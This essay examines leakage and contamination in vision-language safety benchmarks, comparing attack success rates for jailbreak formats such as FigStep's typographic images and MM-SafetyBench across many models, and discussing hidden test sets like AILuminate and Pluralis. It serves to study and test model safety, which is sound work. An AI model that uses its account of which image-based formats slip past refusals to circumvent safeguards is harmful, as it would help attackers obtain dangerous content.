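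The drop from 96.40% on SafeBench to 13.99% on VLSBench overstates the effect of leakage. Hu and colleagues used different judges for the two benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 for SafeBench and GPT-4o for VLSBench. The rewording also made requests both less explicit and milder, and it isn't obvious that a model should refuse to explain how to maintain a gun. Some answers marked unsafe on VLSBench are probably less dangerous than an unsafe answer on SafeBench.

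Qwen2-VL-7B's safe-response rate on VLSBench was 13.77% without safety training, 67.42% after text-only fine-tuning and 78.39% after fine-tuning on VLGuard. Hu and colleagues emphasize the 11-point advantage of multimodal training, but text-only training produced more than 80% of the total gain, even though the benchmark's text is supposed to reveal nothing about the danger. Perhaps Qwen2-VL could already recognize the dangers and only needed to learn to mention them, whereas LLaVA often couldn't recognize them. Most of the new safe responses were warnings, though, and VLSBench has no harmless items, so the model may just have started adding warnings to everything.

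Among released models of that time, GPT-4o had a safety rate of 21.43% on VLSBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.78% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 94.74%. Claude mostly responded with warnings and refused 15.33% of requests, so a model could reach a high safety rate without refusing most requests.

### How text safety data inflates a multimodal score

Suppose that 90% of a benchmark's items leak. A model with LLaVA's text-only results, 96.40% on leaking items and 13.99% on the others, would score

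0.9 × 96.40% + 0.1 × 13.99% ≈ 88%

The model would miss the danger six times out of seven when only the picture showed it, though a reader would probably take the 88% score as evidence that it handles harmful images well. The inflation can begin in the text backbone, years before the vision-language model exists, so a search of the multimodal training data would not reveal it.

The score is reported as multimodal safety but measures text safety. This problem is distinct from item contamination, since the model may never have seen any of the benchmark's questions or images. Its refusals of harmful text may be entirely sound, and they will generalize to new requests that put the harm in the text. Keeping the benchmark private or replacing its items with fresh ones from the same pipeline wouldn't help, because the text of the new items would also reveal the harm.

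The two problems can occur together. Hu and colleagues found that text-only fine-tuning raised LLaVA's safety rate on JailBreakV-28K's original questions from 59.29% to 98.21%, but they don't report checking whether their SafeRLHF sample shared questions with the benchmark. SafeRLHF comes from the same group as BeaverTails, one of JailBreakV-28K's sources. Any shared question would have leaked into training as text, in addition to the visual leakage. A tester could separate the effects by using new questions with the same visual leakage. A model with sound text safety would refuse those too, while a model that had memorized the public questions would refuse fewer of them.

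Studies of models' internals support the idea that text training drives much of the refusal of image requests. In a study of safety neurons in ten vision-language models, Li and colleagues found 48 to 130 per model that mattered for refusing harmful text. Switching these off was the only intervention that consistently reduced refusal in every image condition, whereas switching off neurons associated with visual safety had no systematic effect. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* reports that the internal direction associated with refusing text also works for multimodal inputs. It adds that some components push both harmful and harmless inputs toward refusal, so using this direction to make a model safer can also make it refuse harmless images.

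The blank-image study's results cast doubt on a stronger claim from the safety-neuron study, that whether a model refuses depends primarily on the text. Adding a blank picture changed the refusal rate by up to 34 percentage points. The two studies' findings about mechanism are still compatible, because a model can refuse through a mechanism it learned from text while the presence of an image makes that mechanism easier or harder to trigger.

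### Two opposite results on FigStep

In Zong and colleagues' experiment with LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) on FigStep was still 87.00% after text-only safety training. Hu and colleagues reported a safety rate of 96.40% on images from the same benchmark, which implies an ASR of 3.60%. Lee and colleagues provide a third case with a different model, which is built on Tulu 2.

| | Hu and colleagues | Zong and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
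|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety data | 3,000 SafeRLHF requests, two thirds of them harmful | Safety LLaMA, a text safety set, plus 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples | SafeRLHF preference data |
| Harm in the typed text | Apparently yes | No, if they used the standard FigStep prompt | No, if they used the standard FigStep prompt |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 | List of refusal phrases | Llama Guard 3 |
| ASR before training | 49.39% | 90.40% | 94.8% |
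| ASR after training | 3.60% | 87.00% | 87.6% |

The choice of judge doesn't explain the conflict, because Lee and colleagues used the same judge as Hu and colleagues but got almost the same result as Zong and colleagues. The training data can't fully explain it either, because LLaVA's results already differed by 41 points before any safety training.

Differences in the inputs fit the results much better. When Gong and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the SafeBench questions as text, the attack success rate (ASR) was 57.40%, close to Hu and colleagues' starting point of 49.39%. With the FigStep images and the neutral prompt, it was 84.00%, close to Zong and colleagues' 90.40%. On a 50-question subset, Gong and colleagues also typed out the whole attack, including the words from the image. The larger LLaVA model had an ASR of 60% with this text and 92% with the image, although the information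 was the same. So text-only training seems to have worked when the harmful words were in the text but not when they were only in the image.

Still, the training data probably contributed. Text-only training should have helped with VLGuard's harmful instructions about harmless images, but in Zong and colleagues' experiment the ASR only fell from 87.46% to 85.13%. On AdvBench, without images, it fell from 6.45% to zero. One possible reason is the 5,000 ordinary examples in the training data, many of which would have shown the model answering a question about an image. Hu and colleagues' text-only mixture had no such examples, and their model's safety rate also rose on MM-SafetyBench's typographic images, from 19.70% to 62.38%. Running their text-tuned model on the standard FigStep attack would show how much of the gap comes from the inputs, but they don't report that test.

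### A phrase missing from the text data

Text-only training was clearly weaker than VLGuard training on MM-SafetyBench. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because most of the benchmark's items contain the phrase "the image shows", which never appears in the text-only SafeRLHF data. The text-tuned model may therefore have failed to connect such requests with the ones it had learned to refuse. FigStep's fixed prompt opens with the same phrase, which could also help explain why text-only training did so little there.

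The results for MM-SafetyBench's four versions are partly consistent with this. VLGuard training outperformed text-only training by 7 points on typed questions, which lack the phrase, and by 22 points with generated pictures, 33 with typographic images and 38 with the two combined. But the phrase and the image appear together, so the larger gaps might equally come from moving the harm into the picture. The three image versions all refer to the image in the text, but the lead varies by 16 points among them, which suggests that the kind of image matters too.

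A researcher could easily test this by adding the phrase to typed harmful requests, with no image, and checking whether the text-tuned model refuses fewer of them. The researcher could also add the phrase to some of the harmful and harmless requests in the text safety training data. If that closed the gap, the model's refusals would have depended on the wording of its training data, much as the VLGuard model's refusals depended on the first word of a question.

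### Replacing images with captions

Testers can also do the reverse and turn the image into text. In their Think-in-Safety study, Lou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B caption each image and gave models the caption instead of the image. If a model has good text safety that images bypass, captions should make it safer. The table shows ASR in percent.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench, image → caption | JailBreakV-28K, image → caption |
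|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.49 → 48.21 | 12.50 → 6.79 |
| R1-Onevision | 79.57 → 65.02 | 32.14 → 23.21 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 59.64 → 48.57 | 15.00 → 9.64 |
| MM-Eureka | 60.12 → 50.24 | 11.79 → 10.71 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 61.49 → 55.71 | 33.93 → 29.64 |
| Kimi-VL | 47.74 → 57.56 | 22.50 → 19.29 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 72.26 → 60.06 | 33.57 → 40.36 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 38.45 → 58.52 | 5.71 → 44.29 |

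Five of the eight models were safer with captions on both benchmarks. Lou and colleagues conclude that models detect harmful intent better in text alone, except for the Llama-based models, although Kimi-VL also did worse with captions on MM-SafetyBench. On SIUO, where the text and image are harmless separately but unsafe together, four models improved with captions, three got worse and one didn't change.

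The improvements may not all come from inherited text safety. The captions came from a model roughly ten times the size of most of those tested, so it may have detected dangers that they would have missed. A caption that names the danger also introduces the kind of leakage that VLSBench was meant to remove. Hu and colleagues ran their own caption test on 200 VLSBench items, with captions by GPT-4o. The safety rate rose from 16.0% to 22.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B and fell from 17.0% to 11.5% for InternVL2.5-8B, but with so few items, either change could be due to chance. Qwen2-VL had its highest rate, 29.5%, when it received neither image nor caption. It had no information about the danger in that test, so some of its "safe" responses were probably refusals to answer questions about a missing picture.

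Llama-3.2-Vision's ASR on JailBreakV-28K rose by almost 39 points from 5.71% when captions replaced the images, even though most of the benchmark consists of text attacks whose harmful content was already in the text. The low ASR therefore depended on having an image. The developer may have trained the model to be careful with image requests in general, or the presence of any picture may have made it more cautious. The model could also have learned to refuse this benchmark's images, in which case captions would remove the cue. Repeating the comparison with new harmful requests and with harmless ones would help distinguish these explanations. Memorized images should produce a large rise only on the old items, while general caution should lead to more refusals of harmless requests that come with a picture.

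## Released models on old, new and private test sets

In 2025 most open models still complied with the majority of requests in FigStep, an older public benchmark. It is therefore unlikely that developers routinely train their models to refuse public benchmark items, because new models would then refuse almost everything in the older benchmarks. Such training could still have smaller effects on particular scores, and hidden test items would help to detect them. Existing hidden sets cover typed requests much better than images.

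### Scores on the 2023 benchmarks

Lou and colleagues tested models on FigStep about 18 months after its release. The attack success rate (ASR) was 67.20% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 71.40% for InternVL-2.5-8B and 80.40% for Kimi-VL. The highest and lowest rates were both for proprietary models, at 89.80% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 32.20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode.

These figures limit how many FigStep refusals a model could have memorized. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave no harmful answer to 32.8% of the items. If it refuses 99% of the items it trained on and complies with all the others, it could have trained on at most a third of them (32.8 / 99). The same calculation gives 20% for Kimi-VL and 10% for Gemini. The true shares are probably much lower, because most models refuse some requests they have never seen. VLGuard training brought LLaVA's ASR on FigStep to zero without using any FigStep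 items, so a developer who had trained on the items themselves should have got a far better score than these models did.

The limit doesn't cover items that leaked without refusals. Web data may well contain FigStep images, but Yousaf and colleagues' control run suggests that training on harmful requests alone does little to lower ASR. Later training can also undo what a model has learned. Lou and colleagues compared seven reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that FigStep's ASR was higher in every reasoning model, by 0.8 to 29 points.

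*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for six models that were current in early 2026. The test requests came from HarmBench, a public text benchmark, and were put into five older image formats. Three AI judges voted on each answer, and only a clear and usable harmful answer counted as a success. The table gives ASR in percent for a single try.

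| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench, text image | MM-SafetyBench, picture | MM-SafetyBench, both | HADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1 | 11.9 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3 | 32.7 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.0 | 24.5 | 32.9 | 29.1 | 8.0 |

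The ASRs are much lower than in 2025, but the strict judging and the different requests could explain some of the drop. Memorized FigStep or MM-SafetyBench questions can't explain the low scores, because the test questions came from other sources. Familiarity with the formats still could explain them, and some developers may have trained on HarmBench as text.

Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 33.0% of requests in the FigStep format but only 5.0% in MM-SafetyBench's text images, although both formats show harmful words as text. Qwen3-VL-32B showed the opposite pattern, complying with 11.3% in the FigStep format and 32.7% in MM-SafetyBench's text images. Training on only one of the formats could produce such a gap, but so could the formats' different prompts, and these explanations can't be distinguished without harmless requests in both formats. The two Qwen3-VL models also differ by almost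 26 points on FigStep, which would be odd if their developer had put FigStep-style refusals in training data common to both.

On the newer attacks in *PHANTOM* (2026), newer Qwen models are clearly safer under some conditions and no safer under others. In one part of the results, the average ASR falls from 31.09% for Qwen3-VL-30B to 23.45% for Qwen3.5-27B and 18.82% for Qwen3.6-27B. In another part, the same models have ASRs of 73.45%, 68.27% and 77.27%. A falling ASR on one format is therefore weak evidence about another.

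### A sharp drop on MIS-Hard

MIS-Hard, the harder part of Ding and colleagues' two-image test, is a more ambiguous case. The reported attack success rate is 64.16% for Qwen2.5-VL and 12.78% for Qwen3-VL. Both figures are unconfirmed, but the first is plausible because Li and colleagues measured 78.02% for the older Qwen2-VL in their PRISM study.

Qwen3-VL came out after Ding and colleagues had published MIS, including its training split. The developer may have trained on that split (which would be standard practice), on similar two-image data, or on the test items. Or it may have used none of these and built a model that is better at interpreting two images together and more likely to refuse when their combined meaning is harmful. In each case, the ASR on MIS-Hard would be lower.

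Other results don't show which explanation is right. Qwen3-VL-8B refused only 15.3% of harmless MOSSBench requests before Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned it, so general refusal is unlikely to explain a drop of 51 points. The two larger versions that Azulay and colleagues tested complied with 29% and 45% of requests in MM-SafetyBench's combined format, which dates from 2023. These rates make it less likely that the developer trained on every public safety benchmark, or that the model became much safer across the board.

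The comparison that would separate the explanations is to run both models on new two-image requests that someone else has written, with new topics and a different image source:

excess gain = (fall in ASR on MIS-Hard) − (fall in ASR on the new requests)

If Qwen3-VL is generally safer, its ASR on the new requests should also be about 50 points below Qwen2.5-VL's, and the excess gain should be near zero. If ASR on the new requests fell only from 64% to 44%, the excess gain would be about 31 points. With 500 new requests, the standard error of the 20-point fall would be about 3 points, so chance could not explain an excess gain that large.

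An excess gain would show that MIS-Hard was familiar to the model, but not why. To learn more, a tester could also make new requests with Ding and colleagues' pipeline. The model would do well on these if it had learned the pipeline's style, but not if it had memorized test items. The new set should be about as hard for Qwen2.5-VL as MIS-Hard is, and it needs harmless two-image requests to check for over-refusal.

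### New benchmarks with old items

A recently published benchmark can contain older items. Shi and colleagues built MME-Safety, which has 3,801 image-text pairs, partly from older sets. They screened two of these by hand, keeping 430 pairs from MM-SafetyBench and 129 from SIUO. They then matched each picture with three texts: a direct harmful request, a euphemistic version, and the original benchmark's subtle wording.

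If the final set kept all 559 pairs with their original wording, about 15% of MME-Safety was already public. The other two texts for each picture would add 1,118 near copies and bring the total to 44%. Shi and colleagues disclose this derivation, but someone who saw only a model's overall score might mistake the score for a result on unseen requests.

The mixture also allows an easy contamination check. The group with the subtlest images and texts has between 403 and 433 items, including the 129 SIUO pairs. Shi and colleagues created most or all of the other 290 or so to fill gaps in the older data. A model that had memorized SIUO should do better on the SIUO pairs than on the rest. With so few items, only a gap of 10 points or more would stand out from chance. The check would also require testing a smaller set of reference models that weren't trained on SIUO, to rule out that the new pairs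 are simply harder.

### Public and hidden prompts in AILuminate

If test items are private, evaluators don't have to guess which ones a developer has used. The best-developed example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chat models from MLCommons, a group of companies and researchers that builds shared AI benchmarks. AILuminate uses text prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified professional advice.

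MLCommons divides AILuminate's 24,000 prompts into a Practice set for developers' own testing and an Official set for published grades. One tenth of the Practice set is open to everyone, and the rest is available on request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Practice set has about 12,000 prompts, so the hidden Official set has roughly the same number.

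A model trained on the Practice set can't memorize the hidden Official prompts from it, but may learn their style if MLCommons wrote both sets in the same way. The Official set would then be only a held-out split of the same data.

The division does allow a direct test for memorization. If MLCommons assigned prompts to the two sets at random, a clean model should do equally well on both. With about 12,000 prompts in each set and an unsafe-response rate of 10%, the difference would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so a gap of 2 points would be clear evidence that the model had learned something specific to the Practice prompts. None of the multimodal safety benchmarks discussed here allows as good a comparison.

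### Public requests and hidden attacks

MLCommons has also tested models against jailbreaks. In version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons tested 39 models, some with text and some with images, and every one of them was less safe under attack than on plain requests. The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = (safe responses without an attack) − (safe responses under attack)

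For the image tests, MLCommons used the English part of the Multimodal Safety Test Suite (MSTS), a set of 400 prompts that use 200 images. Each image is paired with one question asking for advice and one statement of intent. For example, a picture of a bleach container goes with a question about whether to drink the contents. Neither the image nor the text is dangerous alone, so MSTS avoids the visual leakage that Hu and colleagues found elsewhere. But the prompts were public, so a developer could have trained on all of them.

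Contamination could widen or narrow the resilience gap, depending on which prompts the model was trained on. Suppose a clean model gives safe responses to 80% of plain requests and 60% of attacked ones, a gap of 20 points. After training on the public plain prompts, it might give safe responses to 95% of plain requests but only 62% of attacked ones. The gap would then widen to 33 points, even though its plain safety score had improved. Training on the attack formats instead would narrow the gap, possibly to below zero.

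Version 1.0 followed in 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models by applying 12 attacks to 264 requests. They left one attack out of the results because the automated judge couldn't handle it. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them. MLCommons doesn't reveal which attacks it used, partly to keep developers from fitting their models to the test and partly to avoid helping attackers.

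Much of the benchmark is less hidden than this suggests. The 264 requests come from AILuminate's Practice set, although Maple and colleagues plan to use the Official set in future. The attacks come from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so developers may have trained against some of them. MLCommons does not disclose which attacks it chose or exactly how it applied them, but the underlying formats may be familiar.

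Three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses with attacks applied than without them. They may have learned to recognize the attacks and refuse them regardless of content, which would be a form of format overfitting. Maple and colleagues also suggest that the models may have failed to understand the altered requests, or that the judge misread the answers. Testing the models on harmless requests with the same attacks applied would help distinguish these explanations.

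Version 1.0 covers only single-turn text requests and has no image tests, although MLCommons still planned in March 2026 to include multilingual MSTS data. The benchmark's hidden attacks therefore cannot show whether vision-language models have overfitted to FigStep or MM-SafetyBench.

### Pluralis and the delayed multimodal release

MLCommons planned to publish a paper and part of a new multimodal dataset in June 2026, followed by a first benchmark release that summer. The paper, *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), appeared in July, but it lists the release of the dataset as a future step.

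Pluralis has 6,448 prompts from six Asian countries and territories, and MLCommons based the method on MSTS. Each prompt combines a short, harmless question with an ordinary picture, which together are risky or offensive in a particular place. In one prompt, the user asks whether to give someone a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral". Regional teams wrote the prompts instead of translating a Western benchmark.

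Parrish and colleagues don't name the three models they tested or the models that judged them. They withhold the judges' names so that developers can't tune their models to score well with those judges. The dataset has 3,811 training prompts, 621 development prompts and 2,016 test prompts. It is unclear whether the test prompts will stay private after the release.

Pluralis is effectively a private set for now, because the models could hardly have trained on unpublished prompts. On the English prompts, the unsafe-response score ranged across countries from zero to 20% for two of the models and from zero to 57% for the third. These scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the models' results on public benchmarks are inflated. That would require testing the same models on a comparable public set, and MSTS is the obvious choice because it has the same kind of question. But Pluralis also requires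 knowledge of local laws and customs, so the tester would have to compare only hazards that are equally well known everywhere.

The present split has a flaw that MLCommons could fix before the release. All 300 Korean scenarios exist in English and in two Korean versions with different levels of politeness. The English training set contains 170 of them, as does the test set for each Korean version. At least 40 scenarios must therefore be in both the English training set and a Korean test set (170 + 170 − 300). A developer who trained only on the published training split would have seen some of the test scenarios in another language. Keeping all versions of a scenario in the same portion would solve this.

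### How testing exposes a hidden set

Testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers requires sending the private prompts to those servers, where the developer may be able to store them. Maple and colleagues left such models out of version 1.0 of the benchmark, both to protect the prompts and because the providers' terms may forbid adversarial testing. The benchmark therefore does not cover many of the most widely used models. Contracts that forbid storing the prompts could help, but outsiders would find it hard to verify compliance.

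Developers can learn about a private test set from their scores, even if the prompts stay secret. Submitting many versions of a model and keeping the best inflates the result, just as model selection on validation items does. With 20 equally safe versions, 264 requests and an unsafe-response rate of 11%, the best version would look on average at most about 3.6 percentage points safer than it is. A developer who studied the results and adjusted the training after each attempt could inflate the result further.

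A test organizer can limit this by allowing only a few official attempts, publishing broad grades instead of exact scores, and withholding results for individual prompts. MLCommons already publishes overall grades for its jailbreak benchmark, although it also reports resilience gaps for each model. Coarser feedback is harder to exploit, but honest developers learn less from it about what went wrong.

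Replacing some of the items in each release limits the damage from any leak, but it makes scores from different releases no longer comparable. The average resilience gap for text models was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

A saved copy of a model with downloadable weights doesn't change, so it can be used to compare the difficulty of retired test items and their replacements. Suppose an old model gives unsafe responses to 20% of the retired items and 26% of the replacements. The replacements are evidently harder, so a new model that responds unsafely to 15% of them may be safer than one that responded unsafely to 12% of the retired items. The old model has to predate the benchmark, or at least not have trained on it. Otherwise its memorized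 refusals would make the retired items look too easy compared with the replacements.

### Small samples behind the grades

Hidden test sets tend to be small because careful writing, human checks and regular replacement are expensive. Version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark has 24 requests for each hazard, so one unsafe response changes a model's baseline rate for that hazard by about 4 percentage points. A model that answered all 24 safely could still have a true unsafe-response rate above 10%. The 1.56% baseline rate for violent crimes, which combines all eight models, comes from only three unsafe responses out of 192.

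Applying 11 attacks to each request produces many more responses but no new requests. If one of the 24 requests is unusually easy to refuse, it will probably stay easy to refuse under several attacks. Maple and colleagues don't publish each model's results for individual hazards, partly because they can't yet give them meaningful margins of error.

The published Pluralis results seem to come from similarly small numbers of items. The scores for Pakistan include 0.0588 and 0.1176, which equal 1/17 and 2/17, and many of the Singapore scores are multiples of 1/30. With so few items, contamination of a few would be impossible to distinguish from chance. Parrish and colleagues describe their grades as preliminary, and the uncertainty ranges often cover two or three grades.

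The automated judges add errors that more prompts won't remove. For models with few violations, the Pluralis judge misses 61% to 68% of the violations that people identify. If it missed two thirds and raised no false alarms, a true unsafe-response rate of 9% would be measured as 3%.

### The case for open benchmarks

Keeping a benchmark private also hides its mistakes from outsiders. Hu and colleagues were able to find visual leakage in four datasets because they had the questions and images. Chen and colleagues found the opening-word shortcut by counting words in VLGuard's public training data. Shi and colleagues removed MM-SafetyBench pairs whose picture and text failed to convey the intended harm. Outsiders could not have done any of this with a private set, so a model's score on a flawed private set may look more trustworthy than it is.

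Most tests for contamination require access to the test items. Developers can't search their training data for prompts they have never seen, and independent researchers can't reword those prompts or write harmless counterparts to them. The organizer of a private set has to do this work or give someone else access. Public items also let small research groups test their own models without applying for access, and let anyone recheck a surprising result.

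MLCommons forbids testing a model that helped to create the attacks, but after running version 1.0, Maple and colleagues noticed that one attack had used Qwen2.5-7B, which was also among the eight models tested. They disclosed the overlap and estimated its effect. If the affected attack was one of 11 equally large groups and succeeded every time, removing it would lower an overall unsafe-response rate of 35%, for example, to no lower than 28.5%. Because the attack list is hidden, outsiders would have had trouble finding this mistake, and readers have to rely on MLCommons to catch others like it.

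Partial disclosure can also help readers interpret a benchmark's scores. Maple and colleagues report that, on a calibration set, their judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and caught 83.6% of unsafe ones. With those error rates, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of any model's responses, however safe the model, but the benchmark's average under attack was only 18.65%. The judge must therefore have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the calibration set, so its published error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's scores. Readers can work this out only because MLCommons published both the error rates and the benchmark average.

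Controlled access is a reasonable compromise. MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses and human labels for authorized auditors and researchers, and a member organization has already reviewed how it implemented the attacks. Reviewers with no stake in the results would add more credibility, especially if they could choose which items to inspect and were free to publish their criticism.

The case for secrecy is weaker for image benchmarks than for new jailbreak techniques, because many test items are ordinary questions about ordinary pictures and would do little to help an attacker. An organizer could keep these items private while they are in use, publish a cryptographic hash of the set so that any later change can be detected, and release the items when replacements are ready. Researchers could then look for flaws and rerun the old evaluations, and developers could train on the retired items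 without affecting the next test.
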